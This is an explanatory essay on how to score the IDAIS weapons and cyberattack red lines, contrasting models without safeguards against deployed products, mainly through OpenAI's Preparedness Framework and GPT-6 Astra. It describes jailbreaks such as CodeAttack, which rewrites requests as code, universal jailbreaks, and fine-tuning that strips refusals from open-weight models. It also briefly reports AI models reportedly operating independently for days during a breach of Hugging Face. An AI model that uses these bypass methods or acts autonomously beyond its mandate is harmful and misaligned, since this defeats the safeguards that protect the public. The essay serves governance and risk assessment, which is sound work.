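# Scoring AI weapons and cyberattack red lines: the model without safeguards or the deployed product

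## The red lines and the two versions of a model

In AI governance, a red line is a limit that no AI system should cross. Scientists have proposed several as a basis for international agreement. Two of them concern misuse: substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, and autonomous cyberattacks that do serious harm. Testing is needed to tell whether a model has crossed either line, and the result can depend on which version the tester has.

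OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows the difficulty. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model met the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. Critical is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator must act. A model meets it if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra built a chain of exploits that, when a hardened browser opened an HTML file, broke out of the browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

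OpenAI released the model two days later. At launch, the public version did defensive work such as secure code review but blocked the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

Scorers who go by the laboratory results will lean towards saying that Astra has crossed the cyberattack red line, while those who go by what an ordinary subscriber can get out of the product will lean towards saying it has not. OpenAI's threshold is also worded differently from the scientists' red line, so meeting the threshold does not necessarily mean crossing the red line.

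### Where the red lines come from

The red lines come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started the series in October 2023. The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, hosted it with the Beijing Academy of AI (FAR.AI, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, 2024).

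The Beijing talks produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Concordia AI counted 24 signatories in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. They included Bengio, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and people from two Chinese AI developers, Zhipu AI and ByteDance. The statement is not binding, and Concordia AI noted that it did not commit either company to any concrete safety measure.

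The signatories meant the red lines to help countries coordinate, and their precedent was the scientific and governmental cooperation that helped avert nuclear war. They asked governments to register large training runs and powerful models, and to make access to global markets depend on domestic rules that meet a shared standard. They put the burden on developers to show, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines. They also wanted working test methods to exist before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing one.

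The weapons line rules out AI systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or that violate the biological or chemical weapons convention. The cyberattack line rules out systems able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The other three lines cover systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance, that act to gain undue power, or that consistently mislead designers and regulators about how likely or able they are to cross any of the other lines.

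In 2024 the cyberattack line was mostly a precaution. By the fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, participants expected non-state actors with minimal technical capacity to gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). Their priorities included stronger safeguards on frontier models.

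### From a trained model to a product

A developer first trains a base model on a very large body of data. This produces a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The developer then trains the base model further to turn it into an assistant and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training adjusts the weights towards the answers they prefer. The tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, along with everything else the model has learned.

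The developer then adds further protection outside the weights. "Safeguards" means all measures against misuse, inside the weights or outside them. For Astra, OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers, offline detection and limits on access. A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. OpenAI also has classifiers that work from the model's internal activity. Offline detection means looking for abuse after it happens, so the company can act against the people behind it.

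In an update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Bengio, calls this layering defence-in-depth. Developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage.

For someone who steals or downloads a model, the location of each safeguard matters more than its quality.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | What a thief or downloader gets |
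|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | The refusals, which further training can remove |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | On the developer's servers | Nothing, if only the weights have left |
| Monitoring and offline detection | On the developer's servers | Nothing |
| Account bans and access limits | In the developer's account systems | Nothing |

One of Astra's safeguards is partly in the model and partly in the deployed product. OpenAI has trained the model to have an adjustable refusal boundary, and it applies a stricter setting to accounts that it rates as higher risk. Someone who stole the weights would get the adjustable boundary and choose the setting themselves.

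Test results also need to be sorted by which version of the model they cover. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes jailbreak tests of the main model alone, with the production safeguards off, and OpenAI warns that these tests measure only one layer of its protection. Such results are evidence about both the product and a stolen copy, at least until the thief retrains the copy. If every layer is on during a test, the result is evidence only about the product.

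The deployed product is not the same for every customer. OpenAI gives advanced cyber access first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through a programme named Daybreak Blue. The benchmark scores in OpenAI's announcement reflect Astra with Daybreak Blue access, not the default configuration. A scorer therefore has to record which tier of access each result belongs to. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits will prevent some legitimate security work by agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

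### A model made for testing

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) use the usual technical names for the two versions in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. The "pre-mitigation" model, or more plainly the unmitigated model, has no safety measures and refuses nothing. The "post-mitigation" model has refusal training, filtering or both, and is normally the version customers use through a chat service or an API (the interface other software uses to send requests to the developer's servers). When all its safeguards are on, it is called the safeguarded product.

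Developers often have no unmitigated model saved from just before they added refusals. Bowen and colleagues explain that a developer may train for several aims at once, so the same round of training can make the model better at chemistry and teach it to decline questions about nerve agents. OpenAI describes alignment work on Astra that runs from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. It would be hard to pick a point in that process when the model was finished but not yet "safe".

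Testers then need a helpful-only model, a version that the developer trains or adjusts to answer every request. Bowen and colleagues made their own from Meta's Llama 3 models by fine-tuning, a further and much shorter round of training. Refusals fell sharply, while the models kept their accuracy on about 400 multiple-choice questions about chemistry relevant to weapons. Multiple-choice questions are a weak proxy for laboratory work, but the result suggests that refusal training had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

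One of OpenAI's biology tests shows why it is worth testing a model without safeguards. The test has 60 unpublished questions on the tacit knowledge and troubleshooting needed to produce a biological threat, and OpenAI uses an expert baseline of 80% as its warning mark. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had declined many of the questions or answered them only in part. When OpenAI counted all those cases as successes, the score rose to 90%. Counting them as failures could hide knowledge that Astra has, but counting them all as successes means assuming it knew every answer it held back, which is why OpenAI calls this kind of adjustment a conservative upper bound. Testing a version that doesn't refuse would narrow the gap between the two scores.

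Helpful-only models also have faults. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta's supposedly unrestricted models still refused persistently when tested "without guardrails". On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, OpenAI's helpful-only Astra did slightly worse than the ordinary version, scoring 0.35 against 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. The difference may be noise or a side effect of making the model helpful-only, and OpenAI reported the higher of the two scores. A scorer would do well to do the same, since the version that refuses less does not always perform better.

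Keeping a helpful-only model for research also creates a security risk, because the developer has to protect another dangerous model from theft, one whose refusals are already gone. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and address it with strict access controls.

### Uplift, jailbreaks and open weights

Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other means available. If 10 novices in 100 complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine and textbooks, and 30 in 100 complete it when they also have the model, the uplift is 20 percentage points. The comparison matters because a model can know a great deal about pathogens and still add little to what a library offers. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry is based on uplift, specifically whether a model gives novices meaningful assistance in creating known severe threats. OpenAI treats Astra as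 High in this field as a precaution and says that further laboratory studies may change that conclusion.

A jailbreak gets a safeguarded product to give help it is meant to refuse. In March 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions published a jailbreak called CodeAttack, which rewrites an ordinary request as computer code. AI Safety in China reported that it got past the safety training of all eight models tested more than 80% of the time. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old, so the figure illustrates the method but can't be used to judge current products.

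A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most dangerous requests in a field. An example would be a fixed passage of text that gets a usable answer when pasted in front of almost any question about enhancing a virus. Developers worry about it more than about a trick that works once, because a person planning an attack needs many answers. Studies use different cut-offs for "most", so two that both report "no universal jailbreak" may have looked for different things.

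The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download and alter. Llama 3 is open-weight, which allowed Bowen and colleagues to remove its refusals without Meta's help. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

Bowen and colleagues say that a model with dangerous abilities and strong refusals may be safe to offer through a suitably restricted API if the developer prevents people from bypassing the safeguards and protects the weights from theft. They say the developer should not give outsiders the weights. This advice about whether and how to release a model is not enough to decide whether it crosses a red line, because a company can have good grounds for a restricted release of a model whose abilities would cross the line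 if others obtained it.

### The scorer's steps

A scorer takes five steps, in this order:

1. Read the red line. Settle which act it forbids, how much harm it requires, and whether it applies to what the model can do or to what users can obtain from it.
2. Test the unmitigated model, through a helpful-only version where necessary. The result depends on elicitation, the effort made in a test to bring out the most a model can do, for instance with better prompts, more tools or longer runs. OpenAI itself calls its capability results a lower bound for this reason.
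3. Test the safeguards on the product as users meet it, against people who are trying hard to break them. New jailbreaks keep appearing, so these tests too give only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do.
4. Count the routes around the safeguards: jailbreaks, stolen weights, use inside the developer's own organisation, and published weights.
5. Combine the results into a verdict. This means estimating the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are counted, and keeping it apart from the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to what other models and tools already make possible.

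## What the wording of the red lines tests

Of the two misuse red lines in IDAIS's Beijing statement, the one on weapons concerns what an AI system adds to other people's abilities, while the one on cyberattacks concerns what the system can do itself. Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is what a thing could do, from a risk, which is what it is likely to do given who can reach it and what protection is in place. Chlorine in a sealed tank is as poisonous as chlorine in the street, so the hazard is the same, but the risk is much lower. Tests of a model without safeguards measure hazard. Classifiers and access limits reduce the risk without changing the hazard.

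### The weapons line

The weapons red line rules out systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction, but the signatories gave no baseline for measuring the increase. A scorer could compare the model with a library and a search engine, or with the best model already on the market. Under the second comparison, the first developer to reach a dangerous level would cross the line, but a rival that caught up a month later would not. That is hard to reconcile with a limit meant for every AI system, so the library and search engine are the better baseline.

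The size of the increase also depends on who can reach the model. In the earlier example, the model raises the number of successful novices from 10 in 100 to 30. If a filter lets only 5 of the 100 reach the model, each of those five still gains 20 percentage points, but the expected number of successes rises only from 10 to 11, an average gain of one point across the whole group. The signatories did not settle which of these two gains has to be substantial. For weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, the group average is a poor guide, because a single success may be enough.

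The word "actors" has no qualifier either. Read literally, the wording would cover a model that is useless to a novice but saves a state laboratory a year of work.

A strict reading of "design" would exclude the help to novices that OpenAI's biology threshold covers, because growing a known pathogen from a published protocol involves no design. A broader reading is more reasonable. FAR.AI's summary of the meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, has "building" where the statement has "design". The second half of the red line also refers to the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which ban production and stockpiling as well as development.

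That second half has its own difficulty, because the conventions bind states and an AI system therefore cannot violate one in the ordinary legal sense. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that several participants at a closed expert session in London in December 2025 wanted to get round this by using strategic litigation and international court rulings to extend the existing treaties to AI. Until a court makes such a ruling, the reference to the conventions is mainly an instruction to scorers to read the line broadly.

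### The cyberattack line

The cyberattack line rules out any system "able to" carry out certain attacks. A system can have an ability it has never used, so it can cross the line even if no attack or financial loss has occurred. The words about financial losses describe the kind of attack a system must be able to carry out to cross the line.

However, "able" can mean having the skill or having the opportunity. A pianist on a train has the skill to play the piano but no piano to play. Similarly, a model on a laboratory computer with no network connection may have the skill to attack a bank but no opportunity. Isolating the computer makes no difference if the red line is about skill, but it counts if the line is about opportunity, as do filters and account bans.

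The word "autonomously" narrows the cyberattack red line. A model that makes human hackers ten times faster does not cross it unless the model can also carry out a damaging attack by itself. The weapons line has no such limit because it covers help given to people. It is unclear how much human input an attack can involve and still count as autonomous. An attack probably counts if a person only picks the target and types one instruction, but not if a person corrects the model at every step.

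The signatories put no figure on "serious financial losses" and did not explain "equivalent harm". Tests don't measure these harms directly, because an attack on a practice network causes no real losses. To apply the red line to Astra, a scorer has to infer from its browser exploit what damage it could do to a real organisation, whose staff may notice the attack and respond.

### Three readings and three cases

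A scorer can read either line as a test of one of three things:

- **The weights.** The line is crossed if the unmitigated model has the dangerous ability.
- **The whole system.** The line is crossed if the model still gives dangerous help, or can still carry out a damaging attack, with its safeguards in place and determined people trying to defeat them.
- **The effect in the world.** The line is crossed when people actually gain the ability to design weapons, or when an attack does serious damage.

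Suppose a model would, without safeguards, give novices substantial help with a biological weapon and be able to carry out a damaging cyberattack alone. Whether it crosses the red lines depends on how they are read and where the model is.

| What the line tests | Locked in a laboratory | Served behind a filter that can be broken | Published for download |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
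| The whole system | Not crossed while access controls hold | Crossed if realistic attackers can break the filter | Crossed if users can remove the safeguards |
| The effect in the world | Not crossed | Not crossed until someone gets serious help or does serious damage | Not crossed until then, but the developer can no longer prevent it |

Testing the weights gives the most stable result, but it treats a tightly restricted model the same as a freely available one. Good safeguards also don't improve the result, so the test gives developers no reason to build them.

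When the test covers the whole system, the filtered product is hard to judge because the verdict depends on how much time, skill and money the testers assume an attacker has. The laboratory case is not entirely safe either, since employees may be able to use the model with the filter off, and they are "actors" too. For a published model, the first two readings are nearly the same because so little of the protection remains after download.

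An effect in the world is the easiest thing to prove but the least useful to a regulator, because it can be proved only once the harm has happened. A scorer could forecast the effect instead, but would then have to assess how strong the safeguards are and how they could be bypassed, which is much the same work as assessing the whole system.

### What the Beijing text supports

Several phrases support testing the weights. The signatories proposed "red lines in AI development" and wanted governance to stop "developed or deployed systems" from breaching them. The "or" implies that a system can be in breach before anyone deploys it. FAR.AI and an editorial note in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* both described the proposal as a ban on developing such systems. Two of the founders had taken a similar position at the first dialogue in 2023. Bengio called on developers to show that their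 approach was safe before training as well as before deployment, and Russell said developers who could not do so should not build their systems, as reported in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

This evidence is a strong argument against waiting for an effect in the world, but a weaker one against assessing the whole system, because a developed system may already include refusals and classifiers.

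Other phrases suggest that the red lines apply to the whole system. IDAIS applied the lines to "systems" but asked governments to register "models" and to have levers to stem the distribution and operation of dangerous ones. A government needs a lever against distribution only if dangerous models may exist before they are distributed. The deception line refers to a system's "likelihood or capability" to cross the other lines. If having a capability were already a crossing, it would be strange to mention likelihood separately. Both points are weak evidence, because the signatories never defined "system" and a short statement from a two-day meeting isn't drafted as carefully as a treaty.

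The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, which matters more in practice. This determines how to score a developer when the evidence is limited, though not which of the three things to test. A developer with a filter of unknown strength has not met the burden, so the accurate entry is "not shown to be safe", which is a weaker finding than "crossed".

How demanding that burden is depends on the proof required. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that does not represent the OECD's views, calls for systems that refuse by design to help with biological weapons and that behave safely for essentially all inputs, including those meant to trick them. It expresses doubt that developers of many current language models could prove this. If that is the standard, the burden of proof alone would keep many existing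 products off the market, whatever the wording of the lines. The post also proposes sharpening a vague line by marking out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them. Nobody did this for the words "substantially" and "serious" in the Beijing text.

On wording alone, the cyberattack line best fits a test of the weights, because "able to" names an ability and the statement covers systems that have been developed but not deployed. The weapons line better fits a test of the whole system, because a model that nobody can access doesn't increase anyone's ability. A scorer who applies one reading to both lines for consistency will have to stretch the wording of one of them.

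### What later agreements add

Two months after the Beijing statement, 16 companies accepted the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a voluntary agreement announced with South Korea. One was Zhipu AI, whose chief executive, Zhang Peng, had also signed that statement. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", would be intolerable, so safeguards count in the assessment. A company that finds a dangerous ability may keep developing and deploying the model if it judges that safeguards would keep the residual risk below the threshold. It promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" only if safeguards cannot do that.

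The Seoul text is also ambiguous. The phrase "unless adequately mitigated" suggests that a threshold marks how dangerous the model would be without safeguards. Elsewhere the companies promise to use safeguards to keep risks below the thresholds, which only makes sense if the risks are measured with safeguards in place. They may also define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. One company could therefore report that a model is over the threshold while another reports that the same model is under it, and both could be keeping their word. At the same summit, the head of Concordia AI described red lines as "risks that may be intolerable to the international community", which is closer to Seoul's language than to Beijing's.

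IDAIS moved in this direction at its third meeting, in Venice in September 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed "early-warning thresholds", capability levels indicating that a model may cross or come close to a red line. Above such a threshold, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. The signatories also wanted ways to check that the safeguards described in a safety case were in place. Under this scheme, a dangerous ability triggers closer scrutiny but does not by itself prove that the model has crossed a red line. This is the best evidence from IDAIS against testing the weights alone. Even so, the signatories kept a longer-term aim of preventing the development of models that "could pose global catastrophic risks", which concerns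 hazard.

The Shanghai statement of July 2025 helps less with misuse, because the meeting focused on AI systems that deceive people and escape control. The organisers' summary, in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, describes red lines for actions that AI must never take. Because it covers actions rather than abilities, the summary fits a test of behaviour better than a test of the weights.

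The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, asking governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The campaign endorses no particular line, but the examples its organisers suggest apply at different stages. For weapons of mass destruction, they suggest a ban on deploying systems that facilitate their development. For cyberattacks, they suggest a ban on the "uncontrolled release" of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, which leaves room for controlled release. They would ban even the development of systems that can copy themselves without permission. This difference makes sense because a self-copying system could cause trouble inside the laboratory, whereas misuse requires someone with access to the system who would misuse it.

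Participants in The Future Society's December session defined the weapons red line by outputs. They said AI systems should not produce responses that help malicious actors develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that technical guardrails should prevent such responses. The session did not reach full consensus on this or any other line. When discussing critical infrastructure, participants also noted that no guardrail can stop every jailbreak. Any sufficiently capable model would therefore eventually violate a ban on every harmful response, so a workable ban needs some tolerance for rare or minor failures.

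The London statement of April 2026, reproduced in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), does not use the term "red line". Its signatories wrote that frontier systems can already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. On a strict test of the weights, that comes close to saying that a model has crossed the cyberattack line. But they asked for testing before deployment, delayed release, identity checks and early access for validated defenders. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang took part in London and had also signed the Beijing statement. The London statement is therefore good evidence of how they would handle such a model now, but weaker evidence of what they meant in 2024.

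### Halting training or banning release

The choice of reading also determines when a regulator has to act. A halt on training comes before the model is finished, when the developer has usually not yet built the product's classifiers or set its access rules, and may not have trained the model to refuse. Tests at that stage can measure the hazard, but any claim about the risk is a forecast about safeguards that do not exist yet. The Seoul companies accepted this kind of forecast when they agreed to continue development only if residual risks "would stay" below their thresholds. IDAIS wanted outsiders to check the forecast, and proposed that states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training of models above the early-warning thresholds.

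A ban on release comes later and rests on better evidence, because testers can attack the actual filter. A developer whose filter fails can strengthen it and try again. By then, however, the dangerous weights exist, and someone can steal them or misuse them inside the company. A regulator who worries mainly about theft or internal misuse has reason to act during training, even if the eventual product would be well protected.

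Unnecessary halts and mistaken releases both do harm. A halt can deprive defenders of a model that would have found flaws before attackers did. The London signatories wanted to give defenders early access to such models, which is possible only if somebody has trained one. If a developer mistakenly releases a model through its own servers, it can withdraw access, although it can't undo harm already done. Publishing the weights is irreversible, which is why Tsinghua AIR's text of the London statement emphasizes delaying open-weight releases.

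A developer that plans to publish a model's weights also has less reason to wait for the finished product before judging the model. Server-side safeguards won't apply to the published weights, so tests of the unmitigated model during training already provide much of the evidence for the release decision.

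## Which version developers' frameworks and laws score

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) provided for two risk scores per model, one without safeguards and one with them, and the score with safeguards decided whether the company could release the model. OpenAI dropped this method in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company scores what the model can do when it hardly ever refuses, and separately judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Astra's Critical rating comes from this later version.

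OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies two sets of public rules, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI also agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

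| Text | Version scored | What a crossing triggers | Can safeguards lower the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's beta, December 2023 | Both, with the same tests | Unmitigated model at High or Critical: tighter security. Safeguarded model above Medium: no release. Safeguarded model at Critical: no further development | Yes, the second score |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Unmitigated model | High: safeguards before release, and security during development. Critical: safeguards during development as well | No, but they decide whether OpenAI may release the model |
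| SB 53 and the EU code, as OpenAI applies them | Model capabilities, then residual risk | No release while the residual risk is unacceptable | Not the capability tier, but they lower the residual risk |
| White House Accord, as OpenAI describes its commitment | No model score; the commitment concerns safety controls | Independent assessments, with no threshold mentioned | Not applicable |

### Two scores for each model in 2023

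In the beta, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It rated each low, medium, high or critical.

For the first score, testers were to look for the worst case they knew of by testing base models with tailored prompts and versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, all without mitigations. OpenAI planned to run these tests before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. For the second score, testers would run the same evaluations on the model with its mitigations.

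OpenAI used the two scores for different decisions. If a model scored High or Critical without safeguards, OpenAI had to strengthen its security so that nobody could bypass the safeguards by stealing the weights. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was Medium or below, and develop it further only if that score was High or below.

OpenAI worked through an example in which a newly trained model scores High for persuasion. The company holds back the release and tightens security. It then adds mitigations until the model's score with them falls to Medium, while its score without them stays at High. It asks for an outside audit if it can find qualified auditors, and releases the model.

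In another example, a new prompting technique leads OpenAI to forecast that a model will reach Critical for cybersecurity within six months. The forecast alone is enough for OpenAI to stop training the model. OpenAI resumes only once it has mitigations, not just plans for them, that would hold the second score at High or below.

Under these rules, OpenAI could release a model that scored Critical without safeguards if mitigations brought its score down to Medium. OpenAI also required dependable evidence that such a model would not start Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. On the readings set out earlier, the release rule tested the whole system and the security rule tested the weights.

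The second score was hard to interpret. In a sample scorecard with invented results, OpenAI described a model that could complete some freelance jobs with assistance, but none once mitigations were in place. Its autonomy rating fell from Medium to Low. A result of zero could mean that the model had lost the ability, or only that it refused when testers asked. OpenAI intended to look for the worst known case in the second round too, which could include jailbreak attempts. It also counted limiting release to trusted parties as a possible mitigation, but rerunning a capability test cannot show whether an access rule keeps the wrong people out.

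### One capability rating since April 2025

When OpenAI dropped the second score, it called re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach". The change log gives no detailed reason, but an example shows the problem. Suppose a product refuses 98 of 100 dangerous questions and answers the other two correctly. It scores 2%, the same as a weak model that tries all 100 and gets 98 wrong. A user with a jailbreak may get a great deal of help from the product but will get almost none from the weak model.

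OpenAI now tries to measure the full capability that an adversary could extract. Testers use the model's highest settings, the best available supporting software and a version that rarely refuses requests for safety reasons. How hard they try to draw out the model's capabilities also depends on the access OpenAI plans to give. If the company intends to publish the weights, testers may fine-tune the model, because anyone who downloads it could do the same. The rating can therefore depend on the release plan as well as the weights.

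Automated tests come first, each with a preset result that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviews the results in a Capabilities Report and can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or expert testing. The group then judges all the evidence, so a test result above the preset level does not determine the rating by itself.

Both the old and current versions of OpenAI's framework allow it to release a model that scores High without safeguards. The old version's limit of medium applied to the score with safeguards. The versions therefore differ less than Fortune (2025) suggested when it reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models after taking appropriate steps, having previously ruled out anything above medium. The model now keeps its High rating after OpenAI adds safeguards, and OpenAI must assess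 each safeguard instead of producing a second score. The change also removed a fixed ceiling. The old version defined "medium or below" for each risk category, whereas the current one requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

A scorer who follows the 2025 method therefore records the capability level separately from whether the safeguards are sufficient, and a better filter changes only the safeguards entry.

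OpenAI also rewrote the thresholds, so ratings from the two versions are not directly comparable. In the beta, a model could reach Critical for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version lowers this requirement to many hardened, critical systems in the real world. The other way to reach Critical, by devising and carrying out a new attack strategy from a general goal, barely changed.

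OpenAI made the comparison more exact for biology and chemistry. For its High threshold, it now compares the help a model gives novices with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The weapons red line has no such baseline. A fixed date like this would provide one, and would hold the first developer to reach a dangerous level and its later rivals to the same standard.

The 2025 version is less useful for scoring nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI moved them from its tracked categories to a list of research topics, which have no High or Critical thresholds. It said that much of the necessary expertise is classified and that builders face physical barriers such as getting fissile material. OpenAI still trains models to refuse requests for help with these weapons and tests the refusals. But the weapons red line covers all weapons of mass destruction, and the lack of a High rating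 doesn't show scorers whether a model helps with nuclear weapons.

### The proof that OpenAI asks for

Before releasing a High-capability model, OpenAI compiles a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, matches each to specific safeguards, gives evidence of how well those safeguards work, and assesses the remaining risk. OpenAI noted that its separate capability and safeguard reports parallel Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

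For misuse, OpenAI must cover every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of three claims:

- Robustness: users cannot get the dangerous help, for instance because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks. The evidence could include attacks by experts and automated tools, with a record of the resources each success took, as well as results from public jailbreak bounties.
- Usage monitoring: if the model does help, OpenAI will stop or catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. The evidence could include how accurately the monitors detect abuse, how fast staff respond and how long it takes to fix a known jailbreak.
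- Trust-based access: the people who get access will not use the model to cause severe harm. The evidence OpenAI suggests is a gradual release to wider groups, with careful monitoring for abuse.

One claim can be enough for a given route. OpenAI could accept that some people will break its filter if it can show that monitoring would catch them in time. Timely detection is more plausible for a long series of fraudulent account sign-ups than for a single answer that supplies the last missing step in making a pathogen, because the user still has the answer after being banned.

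The suggested evidence for trust-based access is the weakest of the three. This matters for Astra because OpenAI reserves Astra's most powerful cyber tools for selected users. Gradual release can reveal abuse by people who already have access, but it is poor evidence about an attacker who behaves normally until the last moment or someone who steals a trusted user's account.

OpenAI presents these tests as illustrations, not a checklist. It says it will set a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard, but the framework contains no figures. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, approved of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Two scorers could therefore both read the framework correctly and still disagree about the same Safeguards Report.

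OpenAI's framework puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Beijing signatories do, but it also lets the developer decide when it has met that burden. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside experts test the safeguards only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and good testers are available.

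OpenAI may also reduce the safeguards it requires in a field if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. This marginal-risk rule does not change the capability rating, which still uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Someone scoring a red line meant for every AI system should leave the rule out, because it would excuse one developer's weaker safeguards on the grounds that another had acted recklessly.

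### What High and Critical ratings trigger

OpenAI and its critics have disagreed about what a High cyber rating requires. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that the company had failed to put required misalignment safeguards in place for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. Such safeguards protect against a model causing harm by acting against its developer's or user's intentions. OpenAI replied that these safeguards apply only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, as Fortune (2026) reported.

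The phrase OpenAI relied on is in the 2025 text's description of the risk. The adjoining list of safeguards calls for protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use and mentions no such condition. The list is the more natural place to look for a duty, so the wording favors the critics, though OpenAI's reading explains why the description mentions autonomy at all. The dispute took on more practical importance in July 2026, when OpenAI models involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reportedly operated independently for days.

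The stricter rule for Critical required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified these in 2025, and it said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might already have reached it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI required its strictest security for all work involving Astra and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Many Astra workloads remained paused, but some training and testing continued because it met the new requirements.

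This was a partial halt. It fits the framework if the new requirements count as the missing Critical standard, but not if OpenAI first had to write that standard into the framework. OpenAI can point out that the 2025 text calls for it to "specify" a standard without stating where. Checking compliance would require the dated document that sets the standard and a record of which Astra training continued before that date.

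OpenAI linked its slowdown to both the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra, so the slowdown does not clearly show what a Critical rating triggers on its own.

### The rewrite after August 2026

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said the new version would bring together its safeguards across training and release. When OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September, it still used the existing Critical threshold, and it set out the safeguards required for critical capabilities in the same announcement.

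OpenAI's later posts show the direction of the rewrite. On 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of argument IDAIS had proposed in Venice two years earlier. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration, acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

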